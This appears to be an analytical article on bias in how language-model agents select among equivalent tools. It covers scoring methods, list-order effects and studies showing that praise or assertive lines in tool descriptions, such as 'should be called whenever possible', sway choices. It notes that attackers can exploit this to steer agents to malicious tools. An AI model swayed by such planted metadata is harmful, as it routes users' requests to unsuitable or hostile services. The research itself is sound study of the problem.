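To set shares in proportion to quality, a researcher has to measure quality and choose a scale. Two services that answer 99 and 98 per cent of calls would get almost identical shares if quality means the success rate. If it is measured by failures, the better service fails half as often and would get two thirds of the calls. Proportional shares can also serve users poorly. If four weather services answer 95 per cent of calls and D answers 75 per cent, shares proportional to success rates would get users an answer 91.7 per cent of the time, barely more than the 91 per cent they would get with equal shares, because D would still receive about a sixth of the requests.

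Experiments that change one thing at a time use invariance as their standard, meaning that an irrelevant change to the metadata should not alter the model's choices. Wang paired two listings and added praise with no factual content, such as "world-class", to one. The effect of the praise is the tool's share with it minus its share without it, so Wang didn't need to assume the original shares should have been equal.

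This makes the method useful even when the tools aren't equivalent. In one test, the praised tool had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as a maximum of three recipients for an email to 120 people. The smaller of the two models picked this unsuitable tool in 16 per cent of trials without praise and in 51 per cent with four kinds of praise combined. With the praise, about half of the requests went to a tool that couldn't do the job, although a split of 51 to 49 is almost perfect by the standard of equal shares.

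Li and colleagues can safely use equal shares as a baseline because every candidate in a comparison carries the altered field equally often. If one of three candidates has it at a time, a model that ignores the field will pick the altered tool a third of the time, even if it always calls the same candidate. In the BiasBusters experiments, the list order also rotates, so a model that always calls the same tool picks every position equally often. Unequal shares among positions therefore show that the order affects the choice, whereas a harmless default could produce unequal shares among tools.

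The invariance standard has its own weakness, because a researcher must first decide which changes are irrelevant. Li and colleagues found that models prefer tools with separate fields for a software project's owner and name to tools with one combined field. The preference weakened in all five models, and reversed in one, when the user's request gave the owner and name as a single path. The models were apparently responding partly to how well the fields fit the request, which is a legitimate reason to choose a tool. A model with a fixed favourite will also pass any test that doesn't change the feature by which it identifies that favourite.

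Another option is to compare one model with others. Catal and colleagues did this to test whether models favour their makers' services, using models without known ties to those companies as controls. In one of their examples, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote code for an Amazon messaging service, while the other models shown used Google's. Measured against equal shares, the common preference for Google would also be a deviation. Comparing the models shows how Nova Pro differs from the others, even if Google's service is popular for good reasons.

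For the same reason, comparing models with one another can't reveal a bias they all share, so Catal and colleagues don't assume that their controls are neutral. This limitation matters because Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model tended to favour the same tools. A researcher who compared any one of these models with the other four would miss much of the bias that a comparison with equal shares would reveal.

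## Calculating the distance from equal shares

Blankenstein and colleagues measure how far each model departs from equal shares with three scores. API bias measures how unevenly the model spreads its calls over the tools, and position bias measures how unevenly it spreads them over the positions in the list. The third score is the average of the two.

### The three scores

Both biases are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two sets of shares is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It equals the fraction of calls that would have to move to turn one set into the other. If there are K tools and tool i gets a share Pᵢ of the calls, then

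API bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|).

The same formula gives position bias when applied to the share of calls that go to each position in the list, regardless of which tool is there.

Suppose that a model handles 500 weather requests and spreads its calls over the five services like this (the numbers are made up):

| Service | Calls | Share | Difference from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
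| A | 250 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| B | 50 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| C | 100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| E | 75 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.60, so the API bias is 0.30. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced call counts twice, once in A's surplus and once in another service's shortfall. To reach equal shares, 150 of the 500 calls would have to move from A, with 50 going to B, 75 to D and 25 to E.

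Suppose 200 of the same 500 calls went to the service in first place, 100 to the second, 75 to the third, 50 to the fourth and 75 to the fifth. The shares are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15. Their absolute differences from 0.20 add up to 0.40, which gives a position bias of 0.20. The combined score is (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.25.

These scores don't show which tool or position the model favours, or how the loss is divided among the others. An API bias of 0.30 could mean that A gets half the calls and the other four get 12.5 per cent each, or that A, B and C get 30 per cent each while D and E get 5 per cent each. If a model never calls D and divides its calls equally among the other four, the API bias is only 0.20. Anyone interested in a particular provider therefore needs the shares themselves.

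The formula also assumes that every trial ends in a call to one of the K tools, but some trials don't. A model that chose evenly among five tools but made no call in a tenth of trials would give each tool a share of 0.18 and get an API bias of 0.05, despite having no preference. Li and colleagues avoid this by leaving out trials without a valid call, which were at most 1.3 per cent of trials in any of their set-ups. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests models' preferences among equivalent tools to tell families of models apart, records missing and malformed calls as separate outcomes.

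### Rotating the list

If service A always stood first, nobody could tell a preference for A from a preference for first place. Blankenstein and colleagues therefore show the model each request five times and move the list along by one place each time:

1. A, B, C, D, E
2. B, C, D, E, A
3. C, D, E, A, B
4. D, E, A, B, C
5. E, A, B, C, D

Cyclic rotation puts every service in every position once. A model that always calls service A therefore spreads its calls evenly over the positions, and its bias appears only in the service score. If a model instead always calls the first service listed, it spreads its calls evenly over the services, and its bias appears only in the position score.

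Five tools can be listed in 120 orders. Trying all of them would take 12,000 trials for each group of tools, instead of 500 with rotation, and the study already needed about 500,000 model runs. Rotation puts each tool in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance which of two tools comes first. In the lists above, B comes before A only once, when B is at the top.

This matters if a model favours two tools equally. Suppose it always calls A or B, whichever is listed first. Over the five rotations, it calls A four times and B once, so it appears to favour A strongly. Over all 120 orders, A and B would each get half the calls.

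Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotation with random orders for GPT-3.5. No tool's share changed by more than about ten percentage points, and part of that change may be due to chance. The drawback therefore seems to have been modest for that model, though they don't report this comparison for the other models.

### Scores for seven models

The following table lists the seven models' average scores over ten groups of tools and three complete runs, from lowest to highest combined score.

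| Model | Year of release | API bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 2023 | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2025 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

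No model scores close to zero on either bias. The API scores range only from 0.249 to 0.370, while the position scores range from 0.168 to 0.504, so most of the difference in combined scores comes from position. Qwen3 has the best combined score because the order of the list affects it least, although its API bias is almost the same as GPT-4.1 mini's.

The ranking changes when models are compared on API bias alone. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is tied for the worst combined score but has the lowest API bias of the seven models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that an application can counter position bias by shuffling the list before each request, whereas API bias is harder to remove. For a developer who already shuffles the list, API bias is therefore a better guide than the combined score.

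The averages also don't show how much groups of tools differ. In the geocoding group, whose tools turn addresses into coordinates, all the models made most of their calls to a single tool, and one tool could get ten times as many calls as another. The shares were more equal in the group of tools that identify a text's language.

The API bias describes the whole group of tools, so it can vary widely even when the ratio between the largest and smallest shares is the same. If one of five tools gets ten times as many calls as each of the other four, the shares are 71 per cent for that tool and 7 per cent for each of the others, and the API bias is 0.51. If three tools get 20 per cent each and the other two get 36.4 and 3.6 per cent, the ratio is still ten to one, but the bias is only 0.16. The ratio is what matters to the providers of the most-used and least-used tools.

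Within a group, models usually had either high API bias and low position bias or the reverse, though in a few cases both were high. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from the rotation. A model that always calls the same tool chooses each position equally often, so a very high API bias forces position bias down, and a very high position bias likewise forces API bias down.

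### Newer models

All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be any published scores for later models on this benchmark. Tests on other tools suggest that newer models have the same kind of problem. When Wang gave models two tools with identical neutral descriptions, GPT-5.4 mini picked the first in 97 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet picked the second in 79 per cent.

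Blankenstein and colleagues' formula turns these figures into position biases of 0.47 and 0.29. With two tools the highest possible score is 0.5, which a model gets by always picking the same position. The limit for K tools is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.67 for three tools, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Scores from lists of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, and GPT-5.4 mini's 0.47 out of a possible 0.5 is more extreme than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 0.504 from a longer list. Wang also used different tools and prompts, so the figures can't show whether models in general have become more or less biased since 2025.

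### Favourites that models share

Blankenstein and colleagues tested whether models favour the same tools by listing each model's 50 selection shares, five for each of the ten groups, and correlating the lists. Five of the seven models favoured similar tools, with pairwise correlations from 0.40 (DeepSeek and Qwen3) to 0.74 (Gemini and Qwen3). The other two, GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, had less in common with these five, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38, and correlated at 0.29 with each other.

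The correlation between models' favourites matters more to providers than any single score. When favourites are correlated, a service that loses calls from one model tends to lose them from others too, and the losses add up. If every model had different favourites, the service would gain calls from some models to offset those it lost from others, and total shares across all users might come out fairly even. Even the highest correlation, 0.74 between Gemini and Qwen3, leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because Gemini's shares account for just over half of the variation in Qwen3's (0.74 squared is about 0.55).

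*AgentProv* uses this remaining disagreement. It gives a model 20 sets of equivalent tools, such as three tools for creating a calendar entry that follow different companies' naming habits, and treats the model's choices as a kind of fingerprint. The order of the tools is random, and their descriptions match in length and structure. The test requires model families to differ on at least some sets, which is compatible with moderately correlated preferences overall.

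### Changing the settings

Blankenstein and colleagues also repeated parts of the experiment with different settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's writing. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text, and higher temperatures give less probable fragments a better chance. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.5. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 2, GPT-3.5's combined score fell from about 0.350 to 0.285, a drop of a little under a fifth.

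The score fell so little as the temperature rose that GPT-3.5 seems usually to have a strong preference for one tool, given a particular request and list order, perhaps because the few words of reasoning it writes beforehand already determine the choice. Mild preferences would mostly fade at higher temperatures. For example, a model choosing between two tools might pick A 70 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent at temperature 1. It would always pick A at temperature 0, but only about 60 per cent of the time at temperature 2.

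A related setting, top-p, excludes the least probable fragments. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0, where it excludes nothing, lowered the score only slightly, from about 0.346 to 0.340.

The effect of model size was clearer. Blankenstein and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Larger versions had lower combined scores, with a notable drop at 32 billion. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), a broader study that isn't about tools, similarly found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally showed more severe position bias. It also found that position had almost no effect on models that wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering.

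Long reasoning may not help as much with equivalent tools as it does with test questions. A model that thinks for longer can find the right answer to a test question and pick it regardless of its position. When five weather services would all do, there is no right answer to find, so the model has to choose on some other basis. The models in Blankenstein and colleagues' experiments wrote only brief reasoning, and Li and colleagues turned the thinking mode off where they could, so neither study establishes how much longer reasoning would help.

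Changing the system prompt shifted which tools GPT-3.5 favoured but didn't remove the bias, whether the prompt was lightly reworded or given a different structure.

All of these checks except the one on model size used GPT-3.5. It was cheap and convenient but not ideal, because it is one of the two models whose preferred tools differed most from those of the rest. Other models may respond more or less strongly to temperature or wording.

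The experiments also test each request separately, so their scores don't capture any influence of earlier tool choices on later ones. In a real conversation, the model can see which tools it has already used. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* introduces a benchmark for this situation and finds that models keep reusing the same tool, even when other exchanges come in between, and that this can lead them to use the wrong tool. For example, if a user asks about the weather in the morning and the model happens to call A, it may also call A for the afternoon's requests.

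### The limits of the combined score

Blankenstein and colleagues interpret combined scores of 0.3 to 0.4 as meaning that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the selection probability would have to move to achieve fairness. Reading the average this way is misleading and makes the problem sound moderate, as some arithmetic that is not from their paper shows.

A model that always calls service A has shares of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its API bias is ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8. When the order of the services is rotated, the model chooses each position equally often, so its position bias is 0 and its combined score, the average of the two, is 0.4. A model that always calls the first service listed has an API bias of 0 and a position bias of 0.8, so its combined score is also 0.4. In the first case, 80 per cent of the calls would have to move to give the services equal shares, although the combined score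 is only 0.4.

Here are the scores for some other simple rules, worked out for the five rotations shown above:

| Rule | API bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a service at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always call A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always call the first service | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin: heads, call A; tails, call the first | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Call A or B, whichever comes first | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
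| Call A or C, whichever comes first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A fixed service for each request, all five equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule with A and C reaches the highest combined score possible with five tools. Over the five rotations, the model calls A three times and C twice, and the tool it calls is always in one of the top three positions. Counting only the surpluses over the equal share of 0.2, the API bias is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the position bias is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

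No rule can score more than 0.5 under rotation. To see why, let *a* be the number of tools that receive more than a fifth of the calls, and *b* the number of places that do.

1. API bias is the total share of those *a* tools minus *a*/5, and position bias is the total share of those *b* places minus *b*/5.
2. If we add the two total shares, we count some calls twice, namely those that go to a favoured tool in a favoured place. The sum is therefore at most 1 plus the share of these calls.
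3. Each tool stands in each place in only one of the five rotations, so any pairing of a tool with a place can account for at most a fifth of the calls. There are *a* × *b* favoured pairings, so the share counted twice is at most *ab*/5, and it can't exceed 1.
4. The two biases together are therefore at most 1 + *ab*/5 − (*a* + *b*)/5, or 2 − (*a* + *b*)/5 if *ab* is 5 or more.

With two tools and three places, the limit is 2 − 5/5 = 1. Two tools and two places also give 1, and no other combination gives more. For example, one tool with any number of places gives 0.8. The average of the two biases is therefore never more than 0.5.

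On this scale, 0.377 is very high. It is three quarters of the maximum and close to the 0.4 of a model that always follows a single fixed rule. If a model picks a service at random in some trials and calls either its favourite or the first in the list in all the others, its combined score is 0.4 times the fraction of trials in which it doesn't pick at random. Such a model would score 0.377 if it picked at random in only about 6 per cent of trials, and would match Qwen3's 0.249 if it did so in about 38 per cent.

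Real models may not behave like this. Some of the seven probably have two favourites in some groups, which can raise the combined score, or different favourites for different requests, which lowers it. For the last rule in the table, the score falls to zero.

The two separate scores are easier to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini's API bias of 0.331 is about 41 per cent of the maximum of 0.8, and its position bias of 0.423 is about 53 per cent. Each of these scores can correctly be read as the share of calls that would have to move, averaged over the ten groups, which is 33 per cent to even out the tools and 42 per cent to even out the positions. Evening out both at once would require moving at least 42 per cent of calls, more than the share implied by the combined score. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it would require moving at least 50 per cent.

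### How much of a score is chance

A model that drew services at random would rarely call each of them exactly 100 times in 500 trials, so its score would be slightly above zero. The amount can be calculated if the trials are independent:

1. Each service's share varies around 0.20 with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 0.018.
2. The average distance from 0.20, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.0143.
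3. Five services contribute this much each, and the formula halves the total: 5 × 0.0143 / 2 ≈ 0.036.

The same is true of the places, so a perfectly even chooser would score about 0.036 on all three measures by chance. Averaging over more groups or repeated runs doesn't remove this chance score, because scores can't be negative and so can't cancel out. It is only about a seventh of the lowest combined score in Blankenstein and colleagues' results, so chance explains little of what they found. Chance matters more when scores are near zero, as they may be after an attempt to correct a model's bias.

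The trials may not be fully independent, since each request appears five times. A model that picked a service at random for each of the 100 requests and kept it in all five rotations would in effect make 100 draws instead of 500, and would get an API bias of about 0.08 by chance. This is still well below the scores in the study.

Chance is a much bigger problem for single requests, because each got only five calls in a run. A model that chose every API with equal probability would get an average API bias of about 0.33 per request by chance, almost exactly GPT-4.1 mini's score.

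### Separating a feature from its position

Total variation distance can show that a model favours service A but not which feature of A is responsible. Some methods for identifying the feature require an estimate of one feature's effect after removing the effect of list order. Li and colleagues use conditional logit, a statistical model that economists and others have long used to study how people choose between products or ways of travelling.

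They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. In each comparison, some of the candidate tools had one version of a feature, such as an input called "location", and the rest had another, such as "input". Conditional logit gives every tool in the list a number of points and turns the points into probabilities:

Probability of picking the tool in place i = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / [exp(βx₁ + γ₁) + … + exp(βx_m + γ_m)]

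Here m is the number of tools, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the tool in place i has the first version of the feature and 0 if it has the second. β is the effect of the feature, and γᵢ is the effect of being in place i instead of last place, so the last γ is always 0. A computer then finds the values of β and γ that make the model's actual choices most probable.

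For DeepSeek V4 Pro and the names "location" and "input", Li and colleagues estimate β at 1.78 in lists of three weather tools. Suppose that one tool has "location", the other two have "input", and position has no effect. The first tool then counts for exp(1.78), or 5.93, and the others for exp(0), or 1 each. The probability of picking it is

5.93 / (5.93 + 1 + 1) = 0.75,

compared with one third if the name made no difference.

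An added preference for first place, with a made-up γ₁ of 1.5, multiplies the weight of the first tool by 4.48. If the tool with "location" is first, its weight is 5.93 × 4.48 = 26.6 and its probability is 26.6 / 28.6, or 93 per cent. If it is last, the multiplier applies to one of the other tools, and its probability falls to 5.93 / (4.48 + 1 + 5.93), or 52 per cent. The probability changes a great deal with the order, but β is 1.78 in both cases because γ₁ accounts for the effect of position separately.

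Li and colleagues also rotate the lists, but they spread the rotations across different requests instead of repeating every request in every order. With three tools, each estimate uses up to 300 trials (50 requests, each with six ways of assigning the versions to the tools). This balance keeps position from distorting the comparison, and the γ terms correct for any remaining imbalance.

The method fails when a model is too consistent. For the task of opening an issue on a software project, Gemini and Qwen picked a tool with separate inputs in every trial. A larger β always fits such data better, so there is no best value, and Li and colleagues report none. GPT-5.4 mini was almost as consistent, and its estimate of 16.23 is so uncertain that the range of plausible values includes zero. Dismissing uncertain estimates would therefore exclude one of the strongest preferences in the study.

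Strong position effects cause the opposite problem. If a model always picks the first of two tools, its choices contain no information about the feature, and the estimate of β can be exactly zero even if the feature would matter without the position effect. In the email task with two tools, just 2 of the 20 estimates were clearly different from zero. With three and five tools, the effects of the input names were clear for four of the five models. Li and colleagues therefore also report plain selection rates, which are still meaningful in such cases.

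Conditional logit also assumes that the relative odds of choosing two tools don't depend on what else is in the list. If A is three times as likely as B in a list of two, it should still be three times as likely when C is added. A single β per feature makes sense only if this is roughly true, and for descriptions it isn't. In the email task with three tools, Gemini's β for a fuller description was 3.50 when one tool had it, making that tool about 33 times as likely to be picked as one without it in the same place. When two tools had it, β was −1.83, making each about a sixth as likely to be picked as one without it in the same place. Estimating β from both cases together gives 0.55, which implies a mild preference that Gemini didn't show in either case.

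## Favouring a tool for its place in the list or its wording

A model has no good reason to prefer one of two identical tools. Faghih and colleagues tested for such a preference in 2025 with 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how accurately models call tools. Each request comes with a single suitable tool, which the researchers listed twice with the same description and inputs. They then counted how often a model used each copy correctly. GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 76.7 per cent and zero.

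GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent, but its preference for the first was stronger than these rates alone would show, because a model could call both copies. It used at least one correctly in 81.0 per cent of cases, so it must have used both in 12.8 per cent (80.2 + 13.6 − 81.0) and the second alone in only 0.8 per cent. However, the copies' names ended in 1 and 2, so part of the preference may have been for the number in the name.

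Wang dealt with this problem by balancing the names between the tools and showing every pair in both orders. With both GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, the first of two identical listings got about 86 per cent of the calls and the second got 14. This gap of about 72 percentage points can't come from the names. Wang also set aside three kinds of task until the method of analysis was settled. On these the gap was 65 points for nano and 35 for mini, which ran only two of the three, so the strength of the effect depends on the task.

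The place a model favours varies between models and between studies. In an earlier, exploratory part of Wang's study, DeepSeek-V3 and three OpenAI models picked the first of two neutral listings in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked the second. But when Li and colleagues gave the same Claude model two tools for placing an order that differed only in their server name, tool name or description, it picked the first one every time.

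The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Wang forced Claude to call one of the tools, set the temperature to 0 and gave the tools made-up vendor names. Li and colleagues let the model decide whether to call a tool, left the temperature at its default and used long labels that joined the server's name to the tool's. Neither study varied these settings to see which mattered. Claude's preference for second place also varied by task in Wang's data. On two kinds of task, it picked the first tool about half the time. Developers who want to know which place a model favours therefore have to test it in their own application.

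### When content outweighs position

A tool's place in the list matters little when only one tool is correct. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested models on lists of 15 tools in five orders, using requests that each had one correct tool. Instruction-tuned models with at least four billion parameters stayed near 100 per cent accuracy wherever the correct tool appeared, apart from occasional drops when a tool with a longer name came last.

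*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, similarly found that shuffling its normally alphabetical list of tools made almost no difference on tasks where a tool helps, but a considerable difference on tasks where none does. The paper suggests that when no tool fits, the order of the descriptions may hint at other ways of doing the task.

Wang gave models a choice of two tools and varied how similar their listings were. GPT-5.4 nano favoured the first tool by 72 points when the listings were identical and by 47 when they were equivalent but worded slightly differently. The gap disappeared when only one tool covered the place the user had asked about, for example when the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi and the other tool was limited to the United States. Small differences in wording didn't reduce the gap for GPT-5.4 mini, and it favoured the first tool by 78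 points when the listings were equivalent.

Many differences between tools are too small to stop models favouring the one listed first. When Li and colleagues gave five models pairs of order-placing tools that differed only in their names, all five picked the first in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. In another comparison, one tool took the customer, item and quantity as separate inputs and the other took them in a single object. GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with separate inputs in 97 per cent of trials and the first-listed tool in only 51 per cent, so list position had almost no effect on its choice. Claude picked the tool with separate inputs in 76 per cent of trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't favour that tool, but it picked a tool with a fuller description over one with a brief description in 81 per cent of trials.

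Real tools usually differ in several ways. Li and colleagues imitated this with pairs of email tools that differed in all four fields: server name, tool name, description and parameter schema. The estimates for Claude were too uncertain to be useful. For the other four models, position still affected selection but no longer determined most choices. A tool's odds of selection rose 2- to 12-fold when it was listed first, and 16- to 90-fold when it had the more common input names.

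The order of the tools therefore matters mainly when a model has no strong preference between them. This is most likely when the tools are equivalent, so order can have a large effect on which of them the model picks, even if it almost never picks a wrong tool.

### Claims and praise

A provider usually can't control where its tool appears in the list, but it can edit the description. In their main experiments, Faghih and colleagues again listed a tool twice, but edited one copy's description. They ran the 258 requests with the two copies in both orders, which gave 516 trials for each edit.

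The most effective single addition was a sentence describing the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and saying that it "should be called whenever possible". With this sentence added, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3 per cent of trials and the original in 10.5 per cent, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven to one. The table shows how many times models used the edited copy for each use of the original. The last column pools ten models, including the two shown separately.

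| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Name of a well-known company or person | 1.1 to 1.4 | about 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Number of users | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Several edits combined | over 11 | over 11 | 3.1 |

The assertive sentence is partly an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions in their prompts, which include tool descriptions. But GPT-4.1 responded at least as much to a bare claim of quality. The claim to be the most effective function gave a ratio of 4.4, while the instruction to call the tool whenever possible gave 3.0 when it appeared alone.

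Including a claim in a tool's description seems to matter more than the size of the claim. For GPT-4.1, adding that over 10,000 users trust a tool gave a ratio of 1.25, and raising the number to ten million gave 1.27. "Developed by OpenAI" worked about as well as "Developed by Google" (1.44 and 1.43), even though OpenAI made the model. Developer names and user numbers had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

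The combined edit was also much less effective across the ten models than with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, so wording tuned on one model may not work as well on others. The published version of the study, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to 17 models. Attackers can exploit the same sensitivity by writing metadata that leads agents to choose malicious tools.

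These edits mix praise with instructions and factual claims, such as that somebody maintains the tool. Wang tested praise on its own in a preregistered study, writing down the hypotheses and method of analysis before collecting the main data. In each trial, the model had to call exactly one of two tools with the same core description. One description could also include praise, and neutral filler sentences kept the two similar in length.

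The four kinds of praise were superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity among developers, claims of approval by unnamed experts, and promises such as delighted users. A script checked that none of the praise contained numbers, units or words about what the tool could do. Adding all four kinds raised the tool's share from 53 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.4 nano and from 47 to 90 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini.

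For comparison, Wang added a checkable specification instead of praise, such as the weather tool's forecast grid resolution and how often its forecast model updated. The specification raised the share by 28 points for nano and 40 for mini. The four kinds of praise together raised it clearly more than the specification did for nano, and about as much for mini. A single superlative raised it about as much as the specification in both models.

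The next table shows how often the models picked the second tool in the list when its wording included praise and the first tool's did not.

| Praise on the second tool | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 8% |
| Promise of good results | 53% | 24% |
| Approval by experts | 56% | 47% |
| Popularity | 67% | 42% |
| Superlative | 86% | 79% |
| All four | 98% | 82% |

A tool listed second got more than half of nano's calls with any one kind of praise. It got more than half of the calls from mini, which has a stronger preference for the first tool, only with a superlative or all four kinds of praise together.

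On the tasks Wang had set aside, using all four kinds of praise together added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect on these tasks, but this part of the study was too small to reliably detect effects below about 16 to 26 points. The main figures are provisional because independent raters had not yet checked the phrases for hidden factual claims. Mini's figures also come from only three of the eleven main kinds of task.

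The evidence for other models is weaker. In the exploratory experiments, five models picked a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in 68 per cent (Claude) to 95 per cent (DeepSeek) of trials. But the sales text was also longer and contained words such as "fastest" that suggest a real advantage. When Wang tested the four kinds of praise separately, Claude stayed within three percentage points of an even split, so its preference for the full sales text may have come from the length or the apparent information rather than the praise.

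A specification in a forecasting tool's description gives a model some reason to prefer that tool, even if the user doesn't need a very detailed forecast. Praise is almost no reason to prefer a tool because any provider can easily add it, and it can even lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the job.

### Promotional words in real descriptions

Blankenstein and colleagues found almost no relationship between promotional language and which real tools models choose, despite what these experiments might suggest. They counted positive words such as "efficient" and "robust" in the descriptions of their 50 tools and correlated the counts with selection shares. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.09 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and none was statistically significant.

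The correlation of 0.13 is weak evidence that promotional words have no effect, because it comes from only 50 tools. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.39. For example, if ten of the 50 tools were described with praise, the praise raised their shares by ten percentage points on average, and shares had a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation would be about 0.2. A study of 50 tools would usually miss an effect of that size.

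The regression that combined the positive-word count with six other features has the same weakness. Its R², the fraction of variation explained, ranged from 0.143 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.387 for ToolLLaMA. But seven columns of random numbers, fitted to 50 tools, would explain 7/49 of the variation on average, or 0.143. The features therefore explained no more of GPT-4.1 mini's choices than random numbers would be expected to. With a standard correction for this effect, ToolLLaMA's figure falls to about 0.28. Blankenstein and colleagues also tried random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships, but these often predicted worse than guessing the average share.

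But sample size can't be the whole explanation. If praise added 40 points in real listings, as it did in Wang's experiments, the correlation in the same example would be about 0.8, which is large enough to detect with only 50 tools. The effect must be smaller in real listings, and there are several likely reasons.

The experiments compared descriptions that were otherwise equivalent, so little besides the wording could affect the choice. Real descriptions also differ in what they say about the service, how clearly they say it and which inputs they ask for. Their praise is often milder too, such as a single "robust" in a sentence about what a tool does, rather than four sentences of pure praise. Counting positive words would also miss phrases such as "should be called whenever possible", an instruction with no obvious praise.

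Praise also helps a tool only if its rivals have less of it. If all five weather services are called efficient, the word gives none of them an advantage. More generally, how often a model picks a tool depends on what else is in the list. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3 model smaller sets of sentiment-analysis tools, its bias scores for pairs varied widely depending on which two tools they chose.

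Wang also tried descriptions taken from real registries. Given a choice between the commercial weather service Tomorrow.io and a listing for the US National Weather Service, GPT-5.4 mini picked Tomorrow.io in 85 per cent of trials, Claude in 82.5 per cent and DeepSeek in all of them. A later run used representative descriptions instead of the vendors' own, and none of the three models clearly favoured either of two code-search tools. The paired tools differed in brand and function as well as tone, so these tests can't isolate the effect of the sales language.

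The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Praise can strongly affect a choice between otherwise similar listings, but the number of promotional words in a real tool's description is a poor predictor of its share.

### Names and inputs

Li and colleagues looked beyond descriptions, changing one field of the metadata at a time in five tasks. For names and inputs, they compared a form that is common in registries with a rarer one. For descriptions, they compared a brief statement of what the tool does with a version that also explained its inputs and, in two tasks, its output. The changes to the parameter schema were as follows:

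| Task | More common inputs | Less common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | to, subject, body | recipient_id, subject, message |
| Get the weather | location | input |
| Open an issue on a software project | owner, repo, title, body | params_dict |
| Place an order | customer_id, item_id, quantity | create_order_requests, containing the same three |
| Propose a change to a software project | owner, repo and others | repository and others |

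Schema changes had the largest and most consistent effects. The researchers split the last task in two, according to how the request named the project, which gave 30 combinations of task and model. In lists of three tools, the schema had the largest clear effect in 19 of the 30 combinations. The median clear effect of the schema multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 46, compared with about 4 for the server name. Fuller descriptions also helped, with 21 clear effects that were all positive, while tool names rarely mattered.

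Server names sometimes had strong effects, but not always in the same direction. When opening an issue, GPT-5.4 mini picked a tool on "github-server" rather than "pygithub-server" in at least 95 per cent of trials. Given the same choice, Gemini picked "github-server" in only 3 per cent of trials when one of the three tools had that server name and in 21 per cent when two did.

The large schema effects don't all have the same explanation. In the task of opening an issue, the less common tool accepts a single dictionary, params_dict, and its schema doesn't list the dictionary's fields, so a model that picks it has to guess their names. All five models picked tools with separate inputs in 93 to 100 per cent of trials, which is sensible if they have no other way to find out what to send. This preference has more to do with the risk of a failed call than with style.

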